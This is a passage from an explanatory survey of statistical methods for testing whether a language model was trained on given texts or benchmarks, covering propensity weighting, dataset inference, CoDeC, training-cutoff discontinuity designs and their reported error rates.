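Their approach also avoids a problem with removing duplicates after the split. Suppose a program removes duplicates within the training set but compares held-out documents only with the training set. If a rare document occurs twice in the corpus, the program keeps one copy when both land in the training set, but keeps both when they land in the held-out set. The held-out set then contains more repeated documents than the training set, even though the original split was random. Removing duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it prevents this.

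Wang and colleagues measured AUCs on Pythia that were all close to 0.5, a little below the average of 0.55 for initial training in *OLMo-Detect*. Repetition might explain part of the difference, since the web pages in the *OLMo-Detect* member set appeared nine times each on average, and small mismatches might explain some of the rest. When the two designs give different results, the shuffled order is more trustworthy because it also balances features that nobody thought to measure. But it requires a developer to publish the training data, its exact order and intermediate versions of the model, so it can't be used to audit a closed model.

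### Weighting by the propensity score

Matching on many features at once soon runs out of partners. The propensity score, a standard tool in medical statistics, reduces all the features to a single number:

π(x) = the probability that a text with features x is a member

The probability applies to the texts gathered for the comparison. The auditor estimates it by training a classifier to separate members from non-members by their features, without using the tested model. The blind baseline uses the same kind of classifier, but here the auditor uses its output to correct the comparison.

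In the example with two topics, π is 0.8 for topic A and 0.2 for topic B. Even and colleagues give each non-member a weight of π/(1 − π), so that the weighted non-members resemble the members:

effect = average score of members − (1/n₁) × sum over non-members of [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] × score

where n₁ is the number of members. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Non-members on topic A get a weight of 4 and those on topic B a weight of 0.25. Their weighted average is

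(20 × 4 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.25 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.56

which equals the members' average, so the gap disappears. Unlike the 40 matched pairs, this calculation uses every text and describes all the members.

Weighting still reduces precision, because a few texts get much of the weight. The effective sample size roughly measures how much precision remains. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100² / (20 × 4² + 80 × 0.25²), or about 31, so the 100 non-members give about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones.

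To test an accusation, the auditor puts the suspect set in the members' place and estimates the probability that a text belongs to it. If the developer did not use the suspect set, the weighted gap should be zero apart from chance error, provided that two assumptions hold:

- **No unmeasured confounder.** Among texts with the same measured features, membership has nothing to do with the score a text would have received without training. Two exam questions might share a topic, length and date while one is much harder, which would violate this if the developer tended to collect easy questions.
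- **Overlap.** Every kind of text found among the members could also have turned up among the non-members. In symbols, π(x) must stay below 1.

These assumptions conflict in practice. The full text of a document contains nearly everything that could matter, but hardly any two documents have the same full text, so there is almost no overlap. A short list of features gives plenty of overlap but may leave out a confounder. The auditor has to choose a description in between, and can't fully determine from the data whether it was the right one.

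Two alternatives avoid relying on the weights alone. In the first, known as the G-formula, the auditor fits a regression to the non-members that predicts a text's score from its features. The regression then predicts what each member would have scored without training, and the auditor subtracts this from the actual score. The second alternative combines the regression with the weights:

combined estimate = G-formula estimate − (1/n₁) × sum over non-members of [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] × (score − predicted score)

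The extra term corrects the regression using its errors on the non-members. The combined estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that with enough data it gives the right answer if either the regression or the propensity model is correct. If an important confounder is missing from the features, both models will be wrong.

Even and colleagues also bound the error of the weighted estimate when the score is based on loss. Leaving aside the level of confidence, it is at most of the order of

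Δ + 1/(η√n) + α√n + β√n

Here n is the number of texts, and α and β are the limits on interference described earlier for a single training run. The new terms are Δ, the average error in the weights, and η, the smallest probability that a text resembling the members would be a non-member. If η is 0.01, dividing by η makes the second term 100 times as large. Adding texts reduces Δ only if it improves the propensity model.

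### Does weighting recover the right answer?

Even and colleagues tested the weighting where they could also obtain comparable non-members, and so knew roughly what the corrected AUC should be.

| Experiment | Uncorrected AUC | Corrected AUC | AUC with comparable non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on simulated data | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.561 |
| Regression trained with added noise to protect privacy | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.504 |
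| Image classifier | about 0.72 | about 0.63 | about 0.65 |
| Small Pythia model fine-tuned on White House titles | above 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

In the first simulation, the correction removed only about two thirds of the bias. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the true propensity scores, and using those gave an AUC of 0.562, which is almost exactly right. The rest of the bias therefore came from estimating the scores, even though the simulated data was far simpler than real text.

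For the image classifier, 90% of the members were clean pictures and 10% had added noise, while the non-members had the opposite mixture. This design guaranteed that the two groups overlapped, and a second image classifier could easily detect the only important difference between them. An auditor will seldom have data that meets these conditions.

The last experiment is closer to a real dispute. The team fine-tuned the model on half the titles of press statements from the Biden White House and held out the other half. They used titles from the second Trump administration as mismatched non-members. A classifier estimated the propensity scores from word counts, and the correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about the value obtained with the held-out Biden titles. But the classifier used only words that appeared in at least 13% of the titles. Such a coarse description leaves a lot of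 overlap between members and non-members. It happened to be sufficient here, but an auditor without the held-out half could not have known that.

The team also applied the correction to Pythia's largest model, using six corpora from the Pile. For arXiv, GitHub and biomedical papers, where filtering had made the non-members unusual, weighting removed most of the apparent signal. For Wikipedia, web pages and Hacker News posts, members and non-members were more alike and weighting changed less. This fits the near-chance results on comparable sets, but it doesn't show that weighting would preserve a real effect.

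### Auditing a finished model for privacy leaks

Cebere's team uses propensity scores for a related purpose, measuring how much a model reveals about its training data. They build on differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one record can change what a training algorithm produces. In the basic version, with parameter ε, adding or removing a record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Auditors try to establish a lower bound on how much the algorithm leaks.

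The audit by Cebere and colleagues needs texts known to be members and texts known to be non-members. An attack labels each text as a member or non-member, and may abstain when unsure. If the labels are right too often for a given level of leakage, the audit rejects that level. When the two sets differ in ways other than membership, some labels will be right because of those differences, so the researchers offer two corrections.

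The global correction treats the difference between the sets as a second source of leakage, with size

ε_shift = the largest value of |log(π(x) / (1 − π(x)))| over all texts

and subtracts it from the total. In the two-topic example this is log 4, or about 1.39. The audit has to find a total leakage above 1.39 before it blames any on the model. A single text whose membership is easy to guess can raise the penalty for the whole set, so this correction is safe but often too severe to detect anything.

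The pointwise correction adjusts each guess separately. In the version used for the experiments, the auditor keeps a correct guess with probability

r(x) = (smaller of π(x) and 1 − π(x)) / (larger of the two)

and otherwise discards it. If π is 0.5, the auditor always keeps the guess. If π is 0.99, r is about 0.01 and the auditor nearly always discards it, because anyone could have guessed correctly from the text alone. The sum of r over all texts is the effective size of the audit. For the 200 texts in the example, r is 0.25 throughout, so the effective size is 50.

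The team first tried both corrections on a simulated algorithm with a known leakage of μ = 2/3. On this scale, zero means no leakage, and at μ = 0.7 no attack can distinguish members from comparable non-members with an AUC above about 0.69. As the researchers made the two sets less alike, the uncorrected lower bound rose above the true value, making it invalid. Both corrected bounds stayed valid, but the global one quickly became useless, and the pointwise one also lost power when the difference was large.

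They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and used passages generated by a second copy of GPT-2 as non-members. Classifiers distinguished the real passages from the generated ones with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, so the sets differed moderately. The corrected figures below are ranges over six propensity models.

| Passes over the training text | Uncorrected bound on μ | Corrected bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
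| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172 to 0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498 to 0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670 to 0.758 |

The corrected bound probably kept rising because of more training on the same passages, rather than a fixed difference between the texts, since the texts were the same throughout. Discarding guesses also makes the audit less sensitive, so the drop from the uncorrected to the corrected bound doesn't measure the bias exactly.

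For image classifiers, the corrected bounds ranged from 0.029 to 0.083 when the developer trained only a small final layer, and from 0.576 to 0.622 when the developer trained the whole model from scratch. This contrast held across the different propensity models, which makes it more credible than any single figure. However, the classifiers were all trained for far more passes over their data than a large language model usually is.

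The audit also starts from known members and measures leakage, so a positive result shows that the model leaks information about its training data. This does not establish that the developer used some other text whose membership is in doubt, which is the question in a copyright dispute.

### Why weighting cannot rescue a date split

Suppose all the members date from before 2017 and all the non-members from after 2022. For a text written in 2016, π is 1, so the weight π/(1 − π) requires division by zero. Weighting and matching both fail because there are no non-members from 2016 to weight or match. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that what holds for recent text also holds for older text.

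Leaving the date out of the features makes the weights possible to calculate, but the remaining vocabulary usually reveals the date. That is how bag-of-words classifiers reached AUCs of about 0.99 on WikiMIA. Even and colleagues prevent infinite weights by limiting π to between 0.01 and 0.99, but the estimate can then depend on a handful of texts. If ten of 1,000 non-members look old enough to get the maximum weight of 99 and the rest get the minimum of about 0.01, the effective sample size is about 10. Those ten may also be unusual texts, such as recent articles about old events.

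Cebere and colleagues prove that no audit can overcome a complete lack of overlap. Applied to dates, their argument compares two imaginary models:

1. The first gives a high score to everything written before 2017 and a low score to everything else. It ignores its training data, so it leaks nothing.
2. The second does the same, but also gives a high score to any text it trained on. It would expose a recent text immediately if its developer had trained on one.

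The two models give identical scores on old members and new non-members. An auditor who rarely accuses the first model must therefore rarely accuse the second, no matter how many of these texts they collect. To tell the models apart, the auditor would need a recent text that the developer had trained on.

In one real example, an earlier study compared emails from the energy company Enron, which are in the Pile, with a separate collection of spam. Five classifiers distinguished the two collections with AUCs of about 0.98. An uncorrected audit would have indicated strong leakage from the model, but after correction the lower bound was zero. The comparison could not detect whether the model had memorized the Enron emails, so the zero is not evidence that it hadn't.

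Even a developer's official test set may lack enough overlap with the training set. The wildlife photographs come with a test set taken by the same cameras as the training set, and its creators describe the two as coming from the same distribution. But classifiers separated them with AUCs of up to 0.847, and the effective sample size fell to 14% of the original. The sets differed in, among other things, which animals appeared and how far they were from the camera.

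### How a sceptic can challenge a propensity model

A developer accused based on a weighted comparison will probably argue that the propensity model left something out. Cebere and colleagues make this argument testable for their own audit, because their correction is safe as long as the published propensities are at least as extreme as the true ones. If they understate the difference between the sets, the audit can lead to a false accusation. Overstating it makes the audit less sensitive.

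A sceptic can therefore try to build a better classifier from the texts alone, use it to guess membership, and keep each correct guess with probability (1 + r)/2, where r comes from the published propensities. If those propensities are extreme enough, the number of correct guesses kept should exceed the number of heads from tossing a fair coin once for every guess, correct or not, only by chance.

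Suppose an auditor overlooked topic in the earlier example and published a propensity of 0.5 for all 200 texts. A sceptic who guesses "member" for topic A and "non-member" for topic B gets 160 right. Since r is 1, all 160 remain, far above the 100 expected from coin tosses, which refutes the published model. If the auditor had published the correct values of 0.8 and 0.2, r would be 0.25 and the sceptic would keep each correct guess with probability 0.625. On average, 100 would remain, which is no evidence against the model.

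A better classifier might still refute a propensity model that survives such a challenge. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the propensity model, the texts and the audit procedure, along with the distribution of propensities and the effective sample size. They also suggest repeating the audit with several classifiers and several ways of representing the texts. Agreement among these audits is encouraging, but they may all miss the same feature. For example, the difficulty of an exam question may barely show in its wording but still affect the tested model's score. The auditor can at best calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain the result.

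## Can a whole dataset be tested against held-out or synthetic text?

Matching and weighting try to correct for differences between the comparison set and the suspect set. Dataset inference should not need this correction, because its comparison set comes from the same source as the suspect set and the owner kept it private. *Dataset Inference* (2021) introduced the idea to detect stolen image classifiers and stolen training data. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models.

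### Many weak scores, one test

In Maini and colleagues' scenario, an author gives a neutral arbiter two sets of text: published passages that the developer may have used, and unpublished ones that it cannot have used. The arbiter, who needs access to the model's token probabilities, then takes four steps:

1. Divide each set at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text. They include loss, Min-K%, ratios to several reference models, and the change in loss after adding typos or swapping in synonyms.
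3. On half A, fit a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for comparison texts. This gives each score a weight.
4. On half B, use those weights to turn the scores into one number per text, then apply a t-test to see whether the suspect texts have a lower average.

The regression combines many scores because no single one works for every kind of text. For example, a score based on swapping synonyms detected members well among philosophy papers but had an AUC below 0.5 on medical abstracts. But with 52 weights to adjust, a regression can separate almost any two small sets by chance, so the final test uses texts that the regression was not fitted on.

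A real difference between the two sets will also appear in half B, whatever its cause. The regression is trained on the labels "suspect" and "comparison", not "member" and "non-member", so it gives weight to any score that separates the sets. The test is therefore very sensitive to both training and distribution shift, and equally so.

Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random divisions and combined the p-values:

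combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The combined p-value is never lower than the largest of the ten, so this step is conservative. Ten p-values of 0.02 combine to 0.18, which is above the 0.1 threshold for a detection.

In the original experiments, with 1,000 texts in each group, the test detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile for Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, and many of the p-values were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When the team compared two groups of held-out texts with each other, no p-value fell below 0.1. But the Pile's makers had set their held-out texts aside at random, and few data owners have a comparison set like that.

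Later versions don't need token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect set and measures how much its output changes, because the change tends to be larger for text the model was already trained on. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works without probabilities, but it makes an exception for developers who used fewer than half of the texts.

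### Who has comparable unseen text?

A benchmark maker who holds back a random portion of the questions has an ideal comparison set. A newspaper may have articles it never ran, and an author may have rejected drafts, the example Maini and colleagues give. Drafts are a doubtful choice because, as Zhang and colleagues objected, final versions tend to be more polished. A draft that closely resembles the published chapter has the opposite problem, because training on the chapter also makes the draft easier to predict, which hides part of the effect.

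Even unpublished texts of exactly the same kind can produce a false positive when used as the held-out set. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 1,400 posts by one blogger into three groups. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on one group, then used dataset inference to compare the other two, neither of which the model had trained on. The p-value was 0.002 with five snippets per post and below 0.001 with 10 to 25 snippets, so the test wrongly reported training every time. A small text classifier could barely tell the groups apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

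Zhao and colleagues blame differences in subject between posts. A random division balances subjects on average, so the more basic problem is probably that the t-test treats each snippet as independent evidence. Twenty-five snippets from a post about one subject are closer to one observation than to 25. Snippets from one post can also land in both halves, which lets the regression use features specific to that post. An arbiter could avoid both problems by keeping each post in one half and calculating the p-value by reshuffling whole posts. An author with a dozen draft chapters would then have only about a dozen observations, however long the chapters were.

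The author also chooses which texts to submit. Zhao and colleagues point out that a dishonest author could submit private texts that deliberately differ from the published ones, and the test would then produce a false positive against an innocent developer.

### Generating the comparison text

Zhao and colleagues have a language model write the comparison set. This "post-hoc" version needs no private text, but it replaces one distribution shift with another, because machine-written text differs from human text. When they asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts, a small classifier based on GPT-2's architecture separated the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases.

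A generator trained on the suspect texts did much better. The team cut the texts into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffled them, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on most of them. For each remaining snippet, they gave the model the beginning and had it write a new ending. The real endings became the suspect set and the generated endings the comparison set. The same kind of classifier now had an AUC of only 0.522.

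Because a small difference is enough to mislead dataset inference, the team also measured the difference and allowed for it, using two classifiers:

- The **text-only classifier** reads an ending and estimates the probability that a machine wrote it. It never consults the model under test.
- The **combined classifier** makes the same estimate from the text together with the tested model's membership scores.

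If the developer did not train on the suspect texts, the extra scores should add nothing. If it did, the real endings should have unusually low losses, which helps the combined classifier to recognise them. For each pair of endings, the auditor calculates

gap = estimate for the generated ending − estimate for the real ending

once with each classifier. Suppose the text-only classifier gives 0.54 and 0.50, a gap of 0.04, and the combined classifier gives 0.58 and 0.47, a gap of 0.11. The scores have then added 0.07 for this pair. A t-test over 1,000 pairs checks whether the average addition is above zero.

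Generated text is usually simpler than human text and so has a lower loss. Without a constraint on its weights, the combined classifier could learn to treat a low loss as a sign of machine writing, and would then outperform the text-only classifier even if the model had not been trained on the data. Zhao and colleagues therefore force every weight to be positive, so that a low loss can count only as a sign of a real ending. This prevents the most likely error, but the test will still falsely indicate training if the real endings are easier to predict for some reason that the text-only classifier misses.

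On 16 parts of the Pile, with a Pythia model of about a billion parameters, all the p-values for text used in training were 0.04 or lower. For unused text they ranged from 0.06 to 1.00, so a threshold of 0.05 gave no errors, though by a thin margin. Four of the 16 unused collections had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, and would have been false positives at the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used.

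### Do examples from the same dataset help the model?

CoDeC, short for "Contamination Detection via Context", needs no comparison set at all. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compute a text's average log-likelihood twice, first on its own and then with another text from the same dataset placed before it. The contamination score is the share of texts whose log-likelihood falls:

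score = (number of texts that the added example makes harder to predict) / (number of texts tested)

An example from an unfamiliar dataset shows the model the format, vocabulary and style, so it usually helps. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt memorised sequences of words. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a strong warning. They also advise comparing several models on the same dataset, because very varied datasets can reach 60% even when the model hasn't trained on them.

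Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated used from unused datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss. But this comparison has the same weakness as a date split, because all the unused datasets appeared after the models' training cutoffs. They also included recent news and new benchmarks, whereas the used ones were mostly large general collections. The CoDeC team got cleaner evidence by fine-tuning four models on chosen datasets, which always raised the scores above 90%.

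Other results in the same paper suggest that CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text. After the team fine-tuned a Pythia model on some questions from the MMLU exam, its CoDeC score was also high on the MMLU questions they had left out. In OLMo 7B, the scores for training datasets had separated from those for other datasets by step 10,000 of 477,000. If the data came in shuffled order, the model had not yet trained on most of the texts CoDeC was scoring. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. A benchmark maker can still learn from a high score that a model has had practice with very similar questions, but that is of little use to an author.

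### Testing the three methods on real benchmarks

The inventors of these methods tested them mostly on large collections of training text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested all three on datasets the size of a typical benchmark, using 25 models with known training data: four Pythia models, three OLMo 2 models, seven medical models and eleven Polish ones. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%). CoDeC scores between 60% and 80% were inconclusive and did not count as right.

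| Method | Parts of the Pile (Pythia) | Benchmark splits (OLMo 2) | Specialised data (medical and Polish models) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-hoc version | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not run | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |
| Total | 56 of 96 | 34 of 51 | 111 of 188 | 201 of 335 |

Even 60% overstates how well the methods performed. In 220 of the 335 evaluations the model had not trained on the text, so a rule that always answered "no" would have been right more often than the three methods combined. Only dataset inference did better than that rule, with 105 correct answers to the rule's 96. The post-hoc version got 13 out of 15 right on OLMo 2 by answering "no" to everything except one GSM8K test. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was the only one of the three benchmarks that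 OLMo 2's developer had used.

### False positives when the splits differ

Benchmarks usually have a train split, which developers may train on, and a test split, which they should not. Using the test split as the comparison set for the train split can produce false positives. OLMo 2 was not trained on the train splits of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but dataset inference flagged both as training data for all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that this happened because the splits differ in difficulty, style or construction.

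Dataset inference produced 14 false positives, all among the 24 evaluations in which the suspect texts were a train split that the model had not trained on, an error rate of 58% for those evaluations. An auditor who suspects a developer of training on a benchmark's train split would run the same kind of evaluation. The test also correctly flagged GSM8K's train split for all three OLMo 2 models, but someone who did not already know whether the models had trained on it could not have told those results from the false positives.

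It also missed 25 of the 48 cases in which the model had trained on the text. These included web pages from the Pile at all four Pythia sizes and a set of medical exam questions for all seven medical models. Some of the misses may be due to Zarzecki and colleagues using a simpler version of the test, with four membership scores where Maini and colleagues used 52, and weights learned from 250 texts per side. Some of the Polish datasets were also small, with about 1,150 to 1,600 examples per split. By contrast, 13 matched pairs were enough in the OLMo 2 experiment, where the researchers had a nearly perfect reference model.

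### Weak synthetic text at benchmark scale

The post-hoc version has to train its generator on the suspect texts, and a benchmark does not contain many. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, the generator produced poor endings, and the text-only classifier recognised them with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Membership scores could improve little on that result. For web pages and the smallest Pythia model, they raised the AUC from 0.880 to 0.899, and for European Parliament proceedings they lowered it from 0.895 to 0.890. The test missed all 16 cases of training, and its only detections were four false positives on posts from the technology forum Hacker News that the model had not been trained on.

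To check whether the shortage of data was the cause, Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with the comparison texts that Zhao and colleagues had released, whose generator had trained on nearly all of each collection. The text-only AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. There were no false positives, but the test still missed training on web pages and Stack Exchange posts at every model size. Zhao and colleagues had detected both on a model of similar size, with p-values of 0.002 or lower, so the shortage of data explains only part of the discrepancy. The settings may also explain some of the failure at benchmark scale. Zarzecki and colleagues generated endings of 128 tokens, while Zhao and colleagues had kept whole snippets to 64 because longer ones came out worse.

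### One split looks like another

CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile that Zarzecki and colleagues tested, including the held-out texts. For the parliamentary proceedings, texts used for training scored 92% to 97% and held-out texts scored 96% to 98%. The method produces this result because an example from either split teaches the model the same format and vocabulary.

Scores also varied with model size. On the GSM8K train split, which all three OLMo 2 models had trained on, they were 86% for the smallest, 56% for the middle one and 17% for the largest. The middle model scored above 80% on the test split, which it had not trained on. Averages over many datasets were in a sensible order, with text from initial training highest, post-training data next and unused benchmarks lowest. But scores in neighbouring groups overlapped too much to show whether a model had trained on any one benchmark.

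Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not public. Dataset inference flagged GSM8K's train split for every model family except Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that split. The comparison has some value because any difference between GSM8K's splits was the same for every model. However, the test misses about half of all real cases, so a negative result is weak evidence that a developer left a dataset out of training.

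### Estimating the share that the developer used

The answer need not be yes or no, because a developer may have used only part of a dataset. If an auditor has known members and known non-members, the simplest estimate is

share used = (mean score of suspect texts − mean score of non-members) / (mean score of members − mean score of non-members)

Suppose the average log-likelihoods are −2.50 for non-members, −2.48 for members and −2.49 for the suspect texts. The estimated share of suspect texts used in training is then 50%. But the estimate would also be 50% if the developer had used none of them and they were just 0.01 easier to predict than the non-members. Because training on a text once has a small effect, a tiny distribution shift can produce a large estimated share.

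*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction to this estimate and a method that needs only non-members. This method gives each suspect text a p-value by ranking its score among the non-members' scores. Unused texts should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while used texts should cluster near 0, so almost all the texts near 1 should be unused. Out of 1,000 suspect texts, about 100 should have a p-value above 0.9 if the developer used none of them. If only 60 do, then about 60% are unused and 40% used. A few used texts may also have p-values near 1, so the method tends to underestimate the share used, which favours the developer.

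This work covers language models, including GPT-NeoX, LLaMA and Pythia, as well as models that combine images and text. Its main purpose is to produce a list of texts used in training, with the expected proportion of errors kept below a chosen limit. Using the estimated share makes that list longer, but with a limit of 10%, the lists still contained only 0.5% to 5.9% of the members on WikiMIA, depending on the model and the score.

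The limit on errors holds only if the known non-members resemble the unused texts in the suspect set. In WikiMIA they do, because both are recent Wikipedia articles. Liu and colleagues suggest that auditors use text written after the training cutoff as the known non-members. But in a real dispute the suspect texts are mostly older, and Duan and colleagues' results show that the error rate can then be several times the stated rate.

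*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which covers only image models. It uses a generator to rework each suspect picture into a comparison picture. It also passes the suspect pictures through part of the same generator, so that both sets carry similar traces of machine processing, and then uses several membership scores to estimate the share of suspect pictures used in training. The average error was between 6 and 13 percentage points on four image models that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a text. It was 22 to 28 points on a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it, and there processing the suspect pictures increased the error.

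An earlier method, DUCI, required training at least one imitation of the suspect model, which Łapacz and colleagues estimate would take 1,500 hours on a high-end processor for one of their generators. Their own method takes about 43 minutes. They did not test it on a model trained on none of the suspect pictures, reasoning that dataset inference already handles that case. When they left the pictures unprocessed, the method overestimated small shares, so an innocent developer would need to know what it estimates when the true share is zero.

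## Can a model's training cutoff serve as a natural experiment?

Dataset inference needs comparison text from the same source as the suspect text, and few owners have any. A training cutoff, the date after which a developer says it collected no data, can provide some. A newspaper's articles from the week before the cutoff should closely resemble those from the week after, except that only the earlier ones could have been in the training data. Economists call this a natural experiment because a rule made for other reasons divides similar cases almost at random. The only difference from the date splits that gave false positives is that less time separates the two groups.

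### The jump at the cutoff

The standard analysis is called regression discontinuity. The analyst fits one line to the scores before the cutoff and another to the scores after it, then measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff itself:

score = a + J × before + b × days + c × before × days + error

Here "before" is 1 for an item published before the cutoff and 0 for a later one, and "days" is the number of days between the cutoff and the item's publication, negative for earlier items. The coefficients b and c let the score change over time at a different rate on each side of the cutoff, and J is the jump in the score at the cutoff. Analysts use only items within a chosen window, such as 120 days on each side, and often give the nearest items the most weight.

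Suppose a model's accuracy on dated questions falls steadily from 64% to 52% over the six months before the cutoff, drops to 45% right after it, and falls steadily to 37% over the next six months. Accuracy averages 58% before the cutoff and 41% after it, a gap of 17 points, but the drop at the cutoff is only 7 points. The other 10 points come from the steady decline, which could mean that the questions got harder or that the model's knowledge went out of date.

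The jump reflects training only if the score would have changed smoothly across the cutoff without it. Even then, J estimates the average effect of being available for training, for articles published right at the cutoff. If the developer collected only half of the available articles, J will be about half the effect of training on an article.

In *SoK*, Meeus and colleagues proposed this design for membership tests and tried a simple version that compared neighbouring months without fitting lines. They used OpenLLaMA, whose training data is public, and the narrow date split described earlier, with arXiv papers from February 2023 on one side and March on the other. A bag-of-words classifier separated the two months with an AUC of only 0.534. The membership tests had AUCs of 0.497 to 0.516 on 200-word passages and 0.487 to 0.522 on whole papers. They did not try a collection-level test, which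 might have found a small effect.

### Benchmark scores by release date

Researchers first used cutoffs mainly to study benchmark scores. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 combinations, the dataset came out before the developer collected the model's training data. In those cases, the model was significantly more likely than in the rest to beat a rule that always gives the most common answer.

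Newer datasets might be harder, so the researchers removed some datasets known to be difficult and checked the difficulty of the rest with language models fine-tuned on each task. A dataset's release year explained almost none of the variation in the fine-tuned models' accuracy (R² = 0.001). This is useful evidence against a general rise in difficulty, but the older and newer datasets covered different tasks. The 192 combinations also reused the same 16 datasets, so they provide much less evidence than 192 independent comparisons would.

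In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) kept the type of task constant by using two websites that had published programming and mathematics puzzles for years. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a stated cutoff of September 2021, and counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. For 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of this count was associated with a 4.5% increase in GPT-4's odds of passing a test case, after adjusting for difficulty. For 1,378 later problems, the change was 0.0% (95% confidence interval −1.4% to +1.4%).

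This pattern is better evidence of contamination than a fall in the average score. Harder problems would lower the average, but there is no obvious reason why they would also make GitHub mentions stop predicting success. However, newer problems had less time to accumulate mentions, so the count may not measure the same thing before and after the cutoff. Results from the other site, Project Euler, were inconclusive because neither model solved any of its problems from after the cutoff.

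### A decline without any leak

In a backtest, researchers ask a model to forecast events that have already happened, as if from an earlier date. If the model trained on news of the outcome, its score will be too good. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to measure this inflation. They compare the model's squared error, (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0, with that of a crowd of human forecasters.

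Zhang and Stadie began with five recent models and used only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data. When they split each model's questions at the middle date, four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual before-and-after check would have wrongly flagged all four for leakage. They attribute the gaps to recency, meaning that a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff. When they restricted all five models to questions from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. A change in the questions over time could also have contributed to the original gaps.

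*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions resolved before their cutoffs than on questions resolved afterward, and attributes the gap to contamination. Contamination may well explain some of the gap, but recency would also make models less accurate on the later questions.

Suppose a model's average squared error before the cutoff is 0.15. Without leaked outcomes, the error could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible value, so leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot narrow this range, however many questions the researcher adds. The researcher must also assume either that the error without leakage changes smoothly at the cutoff or that a second model can be used to estimate how it would have changed.

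One experiment tested the jump on a known leak by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, except that news-style documents about forecasting questions included the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The method found the leak at the right date. At the artificial cutoff, the score jumped by 0.052 for the copy trained on the outcomes and by 0.012 for the other. At a false cutoff 120 days earlier, the estimate for the first copy was −0.014.

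But the jump was about twice the true average gain on the leaked questions, which was 0.024. Because 83% of the revealed outcomes were "no", the model had also learned to lean towards "no", which lowered its scores on later questions. A jump can therefore show that contamination happened without accurately measuring how much the model gained on the leaked questions.

### Does a decline after the cutoff show contamination?

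*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), published at a 2026 conference, reports that the decline depends heavily on how the questions are written, so neither its presence nor its absence is reliable evidence.

One study tested eight models with different training cutoffs on 1,643 multi-step questions, which a language model wrote from mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months. On average, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after a model's cutoff. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of 400 of the papers, all three models tested did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On similar questions from an earlier collection of papers, three other models did worse after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

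Rewriting had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems from dated contests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on problems from after their cutoffs, but the decline disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing the solutions. On questions about news events, rewording turned GPT-4's decline of 1.04 points into a rise of 2.81 points, but only reduced GPT-4o mini's decline from 7.59 points to 4.99.

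A further experiment shows why a flat score does not rule out training on the papers. The team took 40 papers that were certainly in OLMo 2's training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. OLMo 2 apparently drew little on its memory of the papers to answer the second kind, even though it had been trained on them. The difference is large, although 40 papers is a small sample.

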